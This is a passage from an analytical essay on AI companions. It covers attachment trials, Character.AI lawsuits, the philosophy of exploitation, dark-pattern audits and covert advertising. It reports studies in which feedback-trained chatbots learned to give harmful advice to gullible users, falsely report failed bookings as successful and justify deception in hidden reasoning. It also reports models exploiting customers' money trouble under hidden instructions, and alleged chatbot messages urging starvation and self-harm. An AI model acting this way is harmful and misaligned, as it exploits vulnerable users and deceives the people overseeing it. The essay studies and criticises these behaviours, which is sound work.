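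Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship while keeping everything else about it the same. They built a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. The vector is a pattern of numbers they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity. With the vector added, the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have lived experiences. With it subtracted, the model was cold and formal. They made five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts. Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden them in conversation.

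In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census, to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people each had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also randomised the subject of the conversations (personal matters or British politics) and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. Nearly nine in ten people completed each trial.

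The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher with relationship-seeking models | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| How well it seemed to understand them | 10.3 points higher | Fell in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking models |
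| How sad they felt when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking models |

Participants therefore enjoyed the friendly models less as the month went on, but became sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also find in addiction. Declining excitement is not worrying in itself, since it happens in good marriages too. But partners in a good marriage usually come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood each week. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health.

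Some of the sadness had little to do with how friendly the chatbot was. Sadness rose by about two points a week on average across all the versions, so regular contact with even a cold chatbot may create some attachment. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This is especially relevant to how hard it is to leave a chatbot, because people may not notice how attached they are until they have to stop.

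People who discussed personal matters with the model relied on it 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, while the relationship-seeking style raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The gap between personal and political conversations grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A lonely user who brings their troubles to a fairly neutral chatbot could therefore come to rely on it more than a contented user relies on a very friendly one. The trial did not compare these two kinds of user directly.

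A provider can produce attachment without a clingy character. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment and appeal both peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models, while the most intense version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was more than a quarter of the way from Llama's default behaviour to the friendliest version in the trial. Companies often train models on people's immediate preferences, which Kirk and colleagues argue overestimate how much people will like a friendly model in the long run.

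### Why the trials differ

De Freitas and colleagues found a benefit and Kirk and colleagues did not. The two results are compatible, partly because a conversation can make someone less lonely that evening without making them less lonely a month later.

The comparisons also differ. De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with a person and with things people do alone, while Kirk and colleagues compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones, and daily use with a single session. If a cold chatbot relieves some loneliness, comparing it with a friendly one will understate the benefit. Kirk and colleagues measured psychosocial health, which is broader than loneliness and probably harder to change in four weeks.

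The average may also hide larger benefits, or stronger attachment, among lonely people, because Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the population. Participants who were not very lonely to begin with could not become much less lonely. A third of all participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

Neither set of experiments resembles the widower's position after two years. Participants in the month-long trial had not chosen or paid for their character, and they knew the trial would end. The six-point difference in sadness is also modest. It shows that a friendly style can cause attachment, but not that a typical user suffers after stopping.

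The evidence is weaker on whether companions draw people away from human partners. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a diary and interview study of sixteen young adults, reports that participants felt better emotionally but became less interested in human romance. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the AI relationship caused either change. People already giving up on dating may be more likely to start an AI relationship. Its participants match those in Chen and Hiniker's interviews in number and age group, so the two studies may describe the same people and should not count as independent support for each other.

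Bhat's survey shows more clearly what leaving feels like for heavy users. In January 2025, 344 people answered an anonymous questionnaire posted on two Reddit forums about Character.AI, one of them for people trying to quit. Bhat grouped the answers by theme and placed 77% of respondents under loss of control or addictive behaviour. One wrote, "I deleted the app three times... I keep reinstalling it." Another reported still craving the app after almost half a year in a rehabilitation centre.

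Several respondents also felt guilty about leaving. One of Bhat's respondents described every attempt to stop as abandoning someone, and another could not leave a character who had said he would be lonely and wait for ever. Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the farewell experiments, but those participants had known the character for fifteen minutes at most. The respondents' answers suggest that guilt becomes a reason to stay as the relationship lengthens, though nobody seems to have tested this experimentally.

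Character.AI itself added to the difficulty. A screenshot from one respondent shows that the account-deletion page warned users about losing "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". A model generates a character's pleas during the conversation, but the deletion page is a fixed part of the product, so there is much less doubt that the company chose its words. A warning that chats will disappear is useful to someone closing an account, but the mention of love adds no useful information and works best on the users who are most attached.

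### Money trouble, cheap companionship and paywalls

Being short of money cuts people off from care and from company, since train tickets, drinks and club memberships all cost money. A private therapy session in the United States often costs more than $100, whereas Character.AI is free and its paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Choosing the app is reasonable for someone who cannot afford the alternatives. The provider gains influence later, once the user depends on the app and the provider charges for something they need.

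The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against Character.AI's maker over the safety of children, lists benefits the paid tier has offered, including characters with better memory and the ability to skip the waiting room when the site was busy. A subscriber who cancels the $9.99 plan to pay the electricity bill can keep the character, but it may remember less about them. Someone with money to spare doesn't face that choice, so the same price gives the provider more influence over a poorer user who is equally attached.

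How a provider charges affects how much financial trouble a user can get into. A flat subscription limits the loss, but CarynAI, a chatbot copy of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, charged $1 a minute, so half an hour every evening would have cost about $900 a month. If a user borrows to keep talking, the debt becomes a new source of stress, and they may turn to the companion for comfort. In Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds's terms, the companion would then have eased a situational vulnerability but created a pathogenic one.

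Users may also keep a subscription because of what they have already spent on it. Someone who has paid for two years may feel that cancelling would waste that money, although they cannot get it back either way. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) interviewed people with AI partners about how much they had spent and whether the spending had influenced their decision to continue. Larger studies should include these questions.

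Of the three routes, money trouble has the least evidence. Bhat collected no demographic information, so the survey cannot be used to compare richer and poorer users. The month-long trial did not test prices. Chen and Hiniker describe a woman whose arguments on BIMOBIMO used up her free messages. Her case shows how a paywall can interrupt an emotional conversation, but their account does not show that she was short of money. None of this research establishes whether poorer users spend a larger share of their income, go into debt or give up therapy for an app.

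Lack of money may instead protect users from overspending. Few users subscribe, and people with little money may simply stay on the free tier, although they would see more advertisements there. They may also find it harder to replace the companion if it closes, so a provider can have power even over users who have never paid it.

### Low self-esteem, approval and insult

People with low self-esteem have more reason to value approval, and an AI companion can supply it all day. Its approval may also feel safer than a person's, because a companion is unlikely to gossip or lose patience. As users come to trust the companion's opinion of them, it can start to affect what they do. An insult or sudden coldness then hurts more, and they may keep talking to the companion to win back its approval.

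The most common theme, which covered 89.5% of Bhat's respondents, was that users saw the character as a mirror of their own needs and fears. Some clearly valued its approval. One said the character was the only "person" they were comfortable being queer around. Another said Character.AI had kept them from hurting themselves on some nights, but found it frightening to need something unreal so much.

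Criticism could also keep people talking. One respondent said that a character sometimes talked about their body in mean ways, and added, "I felt trapped, like I had to keep responding." This suggests that insults may influence users to continue a conversation they dislike. But it is a single comment, and Bhat did not measure self-esteem, so the survey cannot show that people with lower self-esteem react more strongly.

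Bhat's percentages are a poor guide to users in general. People who post on a Character.AI forum probably use it more than most, and people on a recovery forum have already decided they have a problem. The questionnaire asked directly about uncomfortable and emotionally confusing conversations, which may have encouraged people to recall them. Bhat also did the initial coding alone. The results table puts 74.4% of respondents under eroded boundaries and confusion about consent, while the text refers to "a subset". Bhat calls the findings exploratory, and they are most useful as a list of things that can happen.

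Some users want a character to be unkind. When Bhat searched Character.AI for boyfriends, the popular results included a murderer and an "aggressive, possessive boyfriend", with tens of millions of conversations each. A confident user may enjoy being insulted by a villain in a story they chose, while someone who chose the same character but already believes the insult may hear it as confirmation. A provider would need to know something about the users to tell them apart. Evidence on how chatbots respond to people at higher psychological risk is still exploratory, including *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

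### What Kentucky alleges about Character.AI

The most serious claims about insults come from a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed in January 2026 against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders. Long passages of the public complaint are blacked out. One paragraph says that a chatbot encouraged a user to do something when the user was unhappy with their appearance, but what it encouraged is redacted.

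Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October. According to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), it describes a chatbot that insulted a user who disliked how they looked, using phrases such as "ugly as hell" and "a whale". The chatbot then allegedly recommended starvation to lose weight. The filing says that another chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. It also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre in which a user reported that a chatbot had mocked them as mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves.

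The redacted complaint also alleges that a reporter using an account with a declared age of 16 talked to a "pro-anorexia" chatbot, which recommended an extreme diet and long daily exercise. The Kentucky Attorney General describes it as one of many such chatbots with tens of thousands of interactions. If that is right, users could choose a character built around an eating disorder, so the problem went beyond an occasional bad reply.

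Kentucky still has to prove these allegations. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing does not give everyone's age, though it alleges that at least some were children. The surrounding conversation matters because a user might have asked for a cruel character, or an investigator might have tried to provoke one. That could change what we can infer from the exchange about ordinary use, but it would not make advice to starve acceptable for a user who really was distressed about their weight.

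When Kentucky first sued, the company said in a statement reported in Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) that users' safety and wellbeing were its "highest priority". It pointed to its decision to stop Americans under 18 from having open-ended chats, which it said went much further than the law required. It also said it was disappointed that Coleman had chosen to sue after months of discussions. In October, it did not immediately comment to Reuters on the unredacted passages.

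Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that a journalist who tried the platform that month could not reproduce the alleged behaviour. This is weak evidence about 2025, because the company had since added safety measures and one person can try only a few of the platform's millions of characters. The measures may not last. A coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

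Kentucky's complaint also draws on lawsuits by the families of two teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became withdrawn within about two months of starting to use Character.AI, according to his mother's suit. He began paying for the subscription, and a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to engage only with it. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. Juliana Peralta, who was 13, allegedly grew distant from her friends and family after she started using the app. The complaint cites a television investigation that found she mentioned her suicidal intentions 55 times and the app never alerted her parents.

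If these accounts are accurate, the isolation grew after the users began using the companion, which would suggest that it was partly pathogenic, meaning the companion itself helped cause it. The order of events doesn't prove this, because depression may lead a teenager both to withdraw from people and to use a chatbot more. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer case in January 2026, so no trial will decide what caused his death.

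The complaint accuses the company of exploiting "the developmental vulnerabilities of children and other susceptible users". It quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intentions, and it argues that the company made characters seem human to build attachment and keep young people engaged. Together, these points describe a vulnerability and a way to profit from it. The alleged insults about weight are weaker evidence of exploitation. If the exchange happened as alleged, the company failed to protect a vulnerable user, but it is hard to see what the company would gain from a chatbot that tells a user to starve, since that might well drive the user away.

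## Whether a system without intentions can exploit anyone

When a chatbot tells an unhappy user to starve, probably nobody at the company wanted it to say that. The same goes for many of the pleas and insults that companions produce. A model generates them, sometimes in the voice of a character that another user wrote, and no employee reads them before the user does. But exploitation and coercion are normally deliberate. If the companion has no aims and the provider never chose the message, it is hard to say who exploited or coerced the user.

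The provider may be exploiting users through its product, or the system itself may be exploiting them, in the sense that it behaves as an exploiter would. It is also possible that no one exploits the user but the market as a whole is exploitative. Which view is right depends partly on whether exploitation requires an intention.

### Exploiting someone without meaning to

Coercion is more closely tied to intention than exploitation is. Anderson argues in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that coercion starts with someone who has the necessary powers and intentions, but he allows for accidental cases. Suppose an armed man demands a stranger's wallet as a joke, and the stranger hands it over. Anderson holds the joker responsible, because anyone who could carry out a threat should be careful about saying things that others may reasonably take as threats.

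A provider whose software tells a user that leaving will erase two years of memories is somewhat like a person whose joke is taken as a threat. Perhaps no employee meant to threaten anyone, but the company could erase the memories. The joker at least chose his words, though, so the provider is more like someone who leaves a loaded gun where it may go off. That is reckless, but it is coercion only in a loose sense.

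Steiner (2017), in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, argues that exploitative acts need not be intentional because exploitation is a form of injustice. This is plausible for many cases involving money. For example, a shop whose faulty till overcharges customers owes them a refund even if it never meant to overcharge them.

Unfair deals may be extremely common. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, gives the example of his bus ride to work. The return fare is always $5, but the ride is worth more to him on some days than on others, depending on the weather and whether he has a class to teach. If a fair price divides the gains in some fixed way, the fare should change daily, so most of his journeys are unfair either to him or to the bus company. Nobody can tell which, and it would be odd to call either an exploiter.

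Ferguson therefore adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. Requiring intention would be too strict. He imagines a retailer that opens a shop in a poor region to establish a presence there, knowing it can pay unfair wages. The low wages are only a side effect, but the retailer is still to blame for them. On his final account, A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is to blame for not realising it.

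Steiner and Ferguson disagree about whether a provider exploits lonely users if it gains unfairly from them but has no way of knowing it. Ferguson accepts that a blamelessly ignorant person does not exploit anyone. He applies this even to an imaginary slave owner who has honestly tried to find out whether slavery is wrong, though he thinks such people must have been extremely rare and that slavery would still wrong the slave. Ferguson's account seems better for deciding whom to blame, and Steiner's for deciding who should get their money back.

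### How training can single out susceptible users

A provider can make an exploitative product without anyone designing it to exploit users. When a provider trains a model on feedback or engagement, some replies may score well only with users who are lonely or easily led. If the conversation contains clues about who those users are, the highest-scoring model responds to them differently than to everyone else.

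*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small models that are now well out of date. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users.

In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made most users reward sensible advice and a minority reward encouragement to give in. The chatbot also saw a short description of each user, which suggested that those in the minority were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the researchers removed references to gullibility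 from the descriptions.

Attempts to prevent this often failed. The researchers made safety examples up to three quarters of the training data, which improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful advice. In other conversations, a booking tool kept failing, and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

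The model that targeted 2% of its users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as before training. A provider could therefore run these tests, see nothing wrong and release the model.

The researchers built simulated users who would reward harmful replies, so the experiments cannot show how many real people respond this way. Williams and colleagues answer that their result needs only a small minority of such users. That seems fair, although real ratings are messier than simulated ones and might not reveal the pattern so clearly.

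### What later studies found

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained eleven small models with simulated users, half of whom were susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less, with a rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84 (−1 would mean that every larger model exploited less than every smaller one). Larger models exploited them more in the other two settings, where the correlation was +0.81 when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful and +0.72 when they asked about politics. The researchers traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer users' susceptibility from their writing style.

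In the therapy setting, the larger models also found harmless ways to earn high ratings, so training on feedback doesn't have to end in exploitation. The provider doesn't choose the replies, but it does choose the training method, which probably matters too. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a few replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say and lets its earlier safety training limit harmful replies.

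Real conversations suggest what training on engagement might reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of people who had often exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations among unusually heavy users, and people who already intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn to romance. Still, if a provider rewarded longer conversations in training, its chatbot could declare love and claim sentience more often, even if the provider never asked for either.

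A provider may not need to train the model. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant and a hidden instruction to steer people towards an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund without the instruction, but with it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

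Fourteen models pushed the company's option, and twelve used customers' distress or money trouble to do so, although the basic instruction mentioned neither. Among the nine open models, the rate of such replies was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no issue. For anxiety, the difference was 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, which is mildly reassuring for lonely users, but these models were acting as companies' customer assistants, in fields from insurance to travel, and the result may not carry over to companions. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can evidently build models that rarely do this.

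### The system, the market and the provider

The model in the therapy experiment arguably exploited people, since it treated susceptible users differently because this had earned it higher ratings. Biologists similarly say that a cuckoo exploits other birds, without supposing that it has a plan. Defining exploitation by function also lets an auditor test for it without settling whether a model has intentions. Jiang and colleagues ran such a test by changing one sentence about the customer and comparing the replies.

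Such a test may detect attempts at exploitation rather than successful exploitation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured separately how often a model used manipulation and how well the manipulation worked, in experiments with 10,101 participants on finance, health and public policy in Britain, India and the United States. Jiang and colleagues report that how often a model uses manipulation does not reliably predict how well it works.

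The larger problem with calling a model an exploiter is that an exploiter has to gain something. A rating in training is a number that the provider uses to adjust the model, and the subscription money goes to the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a social system can itself exploit anyone, for the same reason. Even a model with aims of its own would not be an exploiter unless it somehow benefited from the sale.

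Williams and colleagues looked for such aims by letting a trained model write out its reasoning where users could not see it. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. But the researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer. "The model exploits lonely users" is best understood as a description of the model's behaviour, which leaves open who is responsible for it.

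The market might seem a more likely exploiter than the model. Wollner (2019) argues in *Anonymous exploitation* that groups and structures, not only individuals, can exploit people. A competitive market could do this if every provider has to train for engagement or lose users to a rival that does. El and Zou (2025) describe this kind of pressure in *Moloch's Bargain*, where misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences. If the market is the exploiter, correcting one company will achieve little, and rules should bind all providers at once.

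But competitive pressure rarely leaves a company with no choice. Flourish, the wellbeing app in the farewell study, let users leave without manipulating them, though it doesn't sell romance. Even if the market is to blame, a company can still be exploiting its users. Wollner also discusses exploitation by group agents, meaning groups that can act as one, and a company is such a group. It can adopt a goal and keep the proceeds even if none of its employees set out to exploit a user.

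If an AI companion has no intentions of its own, the party exploiting its users is usually best identified as the provider. Suppose a sales manager pays staff by the sale and never asks how they do it, and one of them preys on confused pensioners. The manager didn't choose the victims but did set the incentive, and the firm kept the money. A provider that trains a companion to maximise return visits is in much the same position, although there is no salesperson to share the blame.

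A companion app may run on a model that another company developed. The developer may have left the model prone to using people's troubles against them, while the app company gave it something to sell. Outsiders will struggle to tell the two companies' contributions apart. Jiang and colleagues tested software trained to judge from a conversation whether a company's instruction lay behind a sales push. When the assistants had been told to hide their goal, the software scored 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Training it on a wider range of instructions raised the score to 84%.

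### Characters written by other users

On Character.AI, a stranger may have written the persona, as with the companion that threatened suicide when a young woman tried to leave. That stranger may only have wanted a gloomy love story and normally earns nothing from it. A careless or cruel writer may deserve some blame, but the provider receives the gain that exploitation requires.

The provider can reply that it publishes fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) agrees that companions are fictional characters but rejects this as an excuse. It starts from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe supported by props. A cup can be a prop stethoscope in a children's game, and the text of a novel is a prop for its reader. For a companion user, the prop is the text the model generates, which the user helps to write.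 People can therefore be deeply moved by a companion without being deluded. A woman who had turned ChatGPT into a boyfriend called Leo said she didn't believe he was real but "the effects that he has on my life are real".

Voinea and colleagues hold creators responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee and take steps to prevent. Few people would hold a novelist responsible for a villain's threats, but providers of AI companions can foresee and prevent far more harm than a novelist can. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of young men killing themselves as its hero does, but Goethe could not watch people read or change the copies they owned. Providers can monitor conversations, notice that characters keep encouraging self-harm, and change the model the same week.

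Voinea and colleagues cite Replika's removal of erotic role-play as an example of this control. It is a good example, but Luka acted after an order from a regulator. The change also left many users grieving, which shows that providers can do harm by intervening too.

Voinea and colleagues also argue that providers make the fiction "leaky". Unlike a novel, which ends, a companion is always available, remembers the user's real life and writes in a window that looks like any other text conversation. They presume that companies do this deliberately because it is profitable, which is likely but needs evidence from inside the companies. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up. The notice may prevent some false beliefs, but by Voinea and colleagues' account people become attached to characters they know are invented, so it can't remove the provider's responsibility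 for what that attachment leads to.

The argument concerns responsibility for harm, which is broader than exploitation. A provider that carelessly lets a character recommend starvation may be responsible for the result without having gained from it. The fiction defence is weakest when money changes hands, because a user charged $60 for a voice call loses real money, even though the character's tears may be part of a story.

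### When the provider finds out

Suppose a provider trains its companion to increase return visits and sales, and the character starts picking fights with lonely users, who then buy extra messages to make peace. At first, nobody at the company notices. Steiner could already call this exploitation if the extra income is unfair. Ferguson would first ask whether the company should have noticed. A company that trains its companion to increase sales and sells to lonely people has good reason to check.

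Then an analyst reports that the quarrels happen mostly to lonely users and bring in a tenth of sales. If the managers accept that earning this income wrongs those users and leave the system running, they meet Ferguson's condition for exploitation, even though the model's replies have not changed since the week before. Telling the analyst to stop looking would not excuse them. Ferguson points out that people who keep themselves ignorant are usually to blame for their ignorance.

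The managers' reason for keeping the quarrels also matters. They might keep them for a while because every fix they have tried makes the character worse for everyone. The income is then a side effect, like the retailer's low wages, though the managers may still be to blame. If they keep the quarrels because of the income, the quarrels have become a means of making money. It then makes little difference that nobody designed them, because the company has still chosen them.

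What a provider knows can also turn an accidental threat into something closer to coercion. Suppose a provider learns that its characters falsely warn departing users that their memories will disappear, and it leaves the warning in place because fewer people then cancel. The provider can carry out the threat and now has a purpose in letting the characters make it, so it fills the role of coercer, which no one filled before.

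It is hard to prove what a company knew. The email that Kentucky cites, in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had urged suicide, would show that the company heard of one such conversation, but not that managers knew of a pattern, let alone that they kept it for profit. The farewell study, by contrast, published rates of manipulative goodbyes for five named apps, so their providers can no longer reasonably say that they had no reason to look. Proving what they gained from the goodbyes, and whether they gained it unfairly, would still require evidence from their own records.

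## When charging companion users is economic exploitation

A provider's internal records are hard to obtain, but anyone can download a companion app and see how it charges. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues did this with Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five most popular ones that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise a character.

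### An audit of five apps

The audit had three stages. A researcher, following a script and recording the screen, first opened an account and created a character. The researcher then explored everything open to a free user, including shops, games and settings. Finally, the researcher bought a little in-app currency and a subscription, tried the locked features, and went through the steps for cancelling. For each app, two team members separately annotated the recordings of the later stages, then compared their annotations.

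The table groups the recorded dark patterns by whether they affect the user's information or choices. "Other" covers anything else that seemed to benefit the provider at the user's expense.

| App | Information | Choice | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
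| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Most of the information problems were missing or unclear details. Only seven were obviously false statements, five of them in Replika. Among the choice patterns, 53 gave more prominence to the option that suited the provider. Linky, for example, put its free daily rewards on the subscription screen, so users who came to collect them also saw the plans for sale.

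These totals do not rank the apps by how badly they treat people, because an app with more screens gives auditors more to annotate and a confusing label counts as much as a hidden price. The auditors also disagreed about 12% of the "other" patterns. For example, they reasonably disagreed about whether to count a character thanking the user after a purchase, since shop assistants also thank customers.

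The audit used short sessions and only one scripted user per app, who was new to it, so it shows how providers sell to newcomers but not what they offer someone who has talked to the same character for two years. It also cannot show how many people spend money because of a particular screen. Companion apps change quickly, so some of these features may be different now.

### How attachment becomes payment

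All five apps have their own currency, which users spend on clothes and furniture for the character or on more and better generated content. The currency obscures the real price and leaves users with spare coins they cannot use elsewhere. If coins come in packs of 500 and a dress costs 450, the remaining 50 are worthless until the user buys more. Video games sell outfits in the same way, but companion users are buying presents for a character they may love.

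Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others. One skin tone is unlikely to cost more to provide than another, so the company presumably set the price by what it thought customers would pay.

Linky, Paradot and Replika also give the relationship a level. Users raise it through certain actions, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Games normally use levels to measure progress, but in a companion app they give a user who wants to feel closer to the character a reason to do whatever earns points. When users can pay to speed this up, as in Enjoy-AI Town, the provider is close to charging for affection.

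Linky also has slot-machine games, and card draws in which users spend currency on a random chance of getting something rare. These depend less on attachment. Many mobile games sell random draws, and the objections to gambling apply to them with or without a companion. The companion contributes by bringing users back to the app that offers these games.

Hidden prices use the relationship more directly. Paradot displayed a message that the character was forming memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the auditor clicked to see them. A newspaper does much the same when it cuts off an article after two paragraphs, but the wish to know what a loved one remembers about you is probably stronger than the wish to finish an article.

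*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026), an article by a legal scholar at Durham University, describes a similar case. Another researcher, Claire Boine, had set Replika to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the character said it missed her and offered a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to unblur it. Boine could hardly have become attached in three minutes, so the pitch relied on surprise and sexual curiosity. The same offer from a character she had known for a year would also have relied on her affection for it.

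Only one of the five apps, Nomi, made it clear how to cancel a subscription. Unclear cancellation would be unfair in any product, and people have long complained about it at gyms. Companion apps also have a character who responds when the user plans to leave. When the auditor said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Linky's character asked "Why would you do that?" and Replika's also asked for the reason. HiWaifu's made the user feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a portrait with a blank expression. A phone company's agent also asks why a customer is leaving, but the customer knows that the agent is paid to ask.

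Most of these purchases are small. Figueroa argues that this makes the harm easy to miss, because it builds up over many prompts rather than in one large bill. He cites a man whose wife found out that he had spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for an AI girlfriend. The total alone doesn't prove exploitation, since people spend that much on hobbies such as boating. One would also need to know whether he had kept track of the spending and what the app did to encourage it.

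### Charging a lonely user more

An invented example shows how to apply the fair-price test. Ana and Ben subscribe to the same companion, which costs the provider $8 a month to run for each of them. New customers pay $20 a month. The provider uses software to infer from Ben's chats that he is lonely, then renews his subscription at $35, while Ana still pays $20. The provider now makes $27 a month from Ben and $12 from Ana. Ben pays $180 a year more than Ana for the same service.

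If the new-customer price is the best available measure of a fair price, as it seems to be on Wertheimer's account, Ben pays $15 a month too much. He is like Locke's captain, who had to pay more for an anchor because he was in trouble.

The provider's need for money to stay in business could justify charging Ben slightly more, but not another $15 a month. Suppose it has 1,000 subscribers and charges 900 of them the standard $20 and the other 100 the lonely rate of $35. It collects 900 × $20 + 100 × $35 = $21,500 a month. It would collect the same amount by charging everyone $21.50, which is $1.50 above the standard rate, assuming that nobody left.

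Ben's surcharge also differs from a cinema's student discount, which the provider might cite in its defence. A student discount lowers the price for people who tend to have less money, but Ben pays more because he needs the product more. Advertising $35 as the standard price and giving contented users a $15 discount wouldn't change what Ben pays. If the software had detected that Ben was broke and cut his price to $10, it would have used what he confided to help him.

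Now suppose Ana and Ben both pay $20, and each sees ten offers a month for a $5 voice call. When the offers come at random times, each buys two calls and spends $10. The provider then starts sending Ben's offers just after he has written something despairing. He buys six calls and spends $30.

The relevant comparison is between what Ben buys when the provider times its offers to his distress and what he buys when it doesn't. The timing earns the provider an extra $20 a month. Comparing prices would reveal nothing wrong, because every customer pays $5.

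Some of that $20 may be fair. A call may be worth more to Ben on a bad night, just as an umbrella is worth more in the rain, and a shop that moves its umbrellas to the door on wet days exploits nobody. It matters whether distress makes the call more valuable to him or only makes him worse at judging its value. A rough check is to ask him the next day. If he is glad of one of the four extra calls and regrets the other three, the provider has made $15 from decisions he rejects when calm. Goodin could object to all four, because the provider chose those moments to take advantage of him.

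No one seems to have documented a companion app that charges people more because it has inferred that they are lonely, or one that times its offers to their distress. Rauh and colleagues could not have detected different prices for different users, because they had only one user per app. An auditor would need to run pairs of accounts that differed only in what the user told the character, for long enough to reach a renewal. In the closest documented case of timing, a BIMOBIMO user's quarrels with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, but there is no evidence that the provider planned the quarrels.

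### Advertising in the companion's voice

Advertisers can also pay to use the trust that users place in a chatbot. Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, calls this the "fake friend dilemma": users believe that a chatbot is acting in their interest when it is serving someone else's. The paper's examples are deliberately speculative. Erickson prompted ChatGPT to include advertising in replies to a depressed user. One reply ended with a separate line promoting a mattress. Others worked the product into the advice, recommending a "refreshing Pepsi", an antidepressant, and a brand of vodka as a quick boost.

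The mattress line is annoying but easy to recognise. People tend to be more sceptical when they know someone is selling them something, and an advertisement disguised as advice avoids that scepticism. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea beyond covert advertising to political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

Experiments suggest that chatbots are good at this kind of selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling the participants. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books. The participants had no relationship with the chatbot, so the experiments cannot show whether attachment would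 increase the effect.

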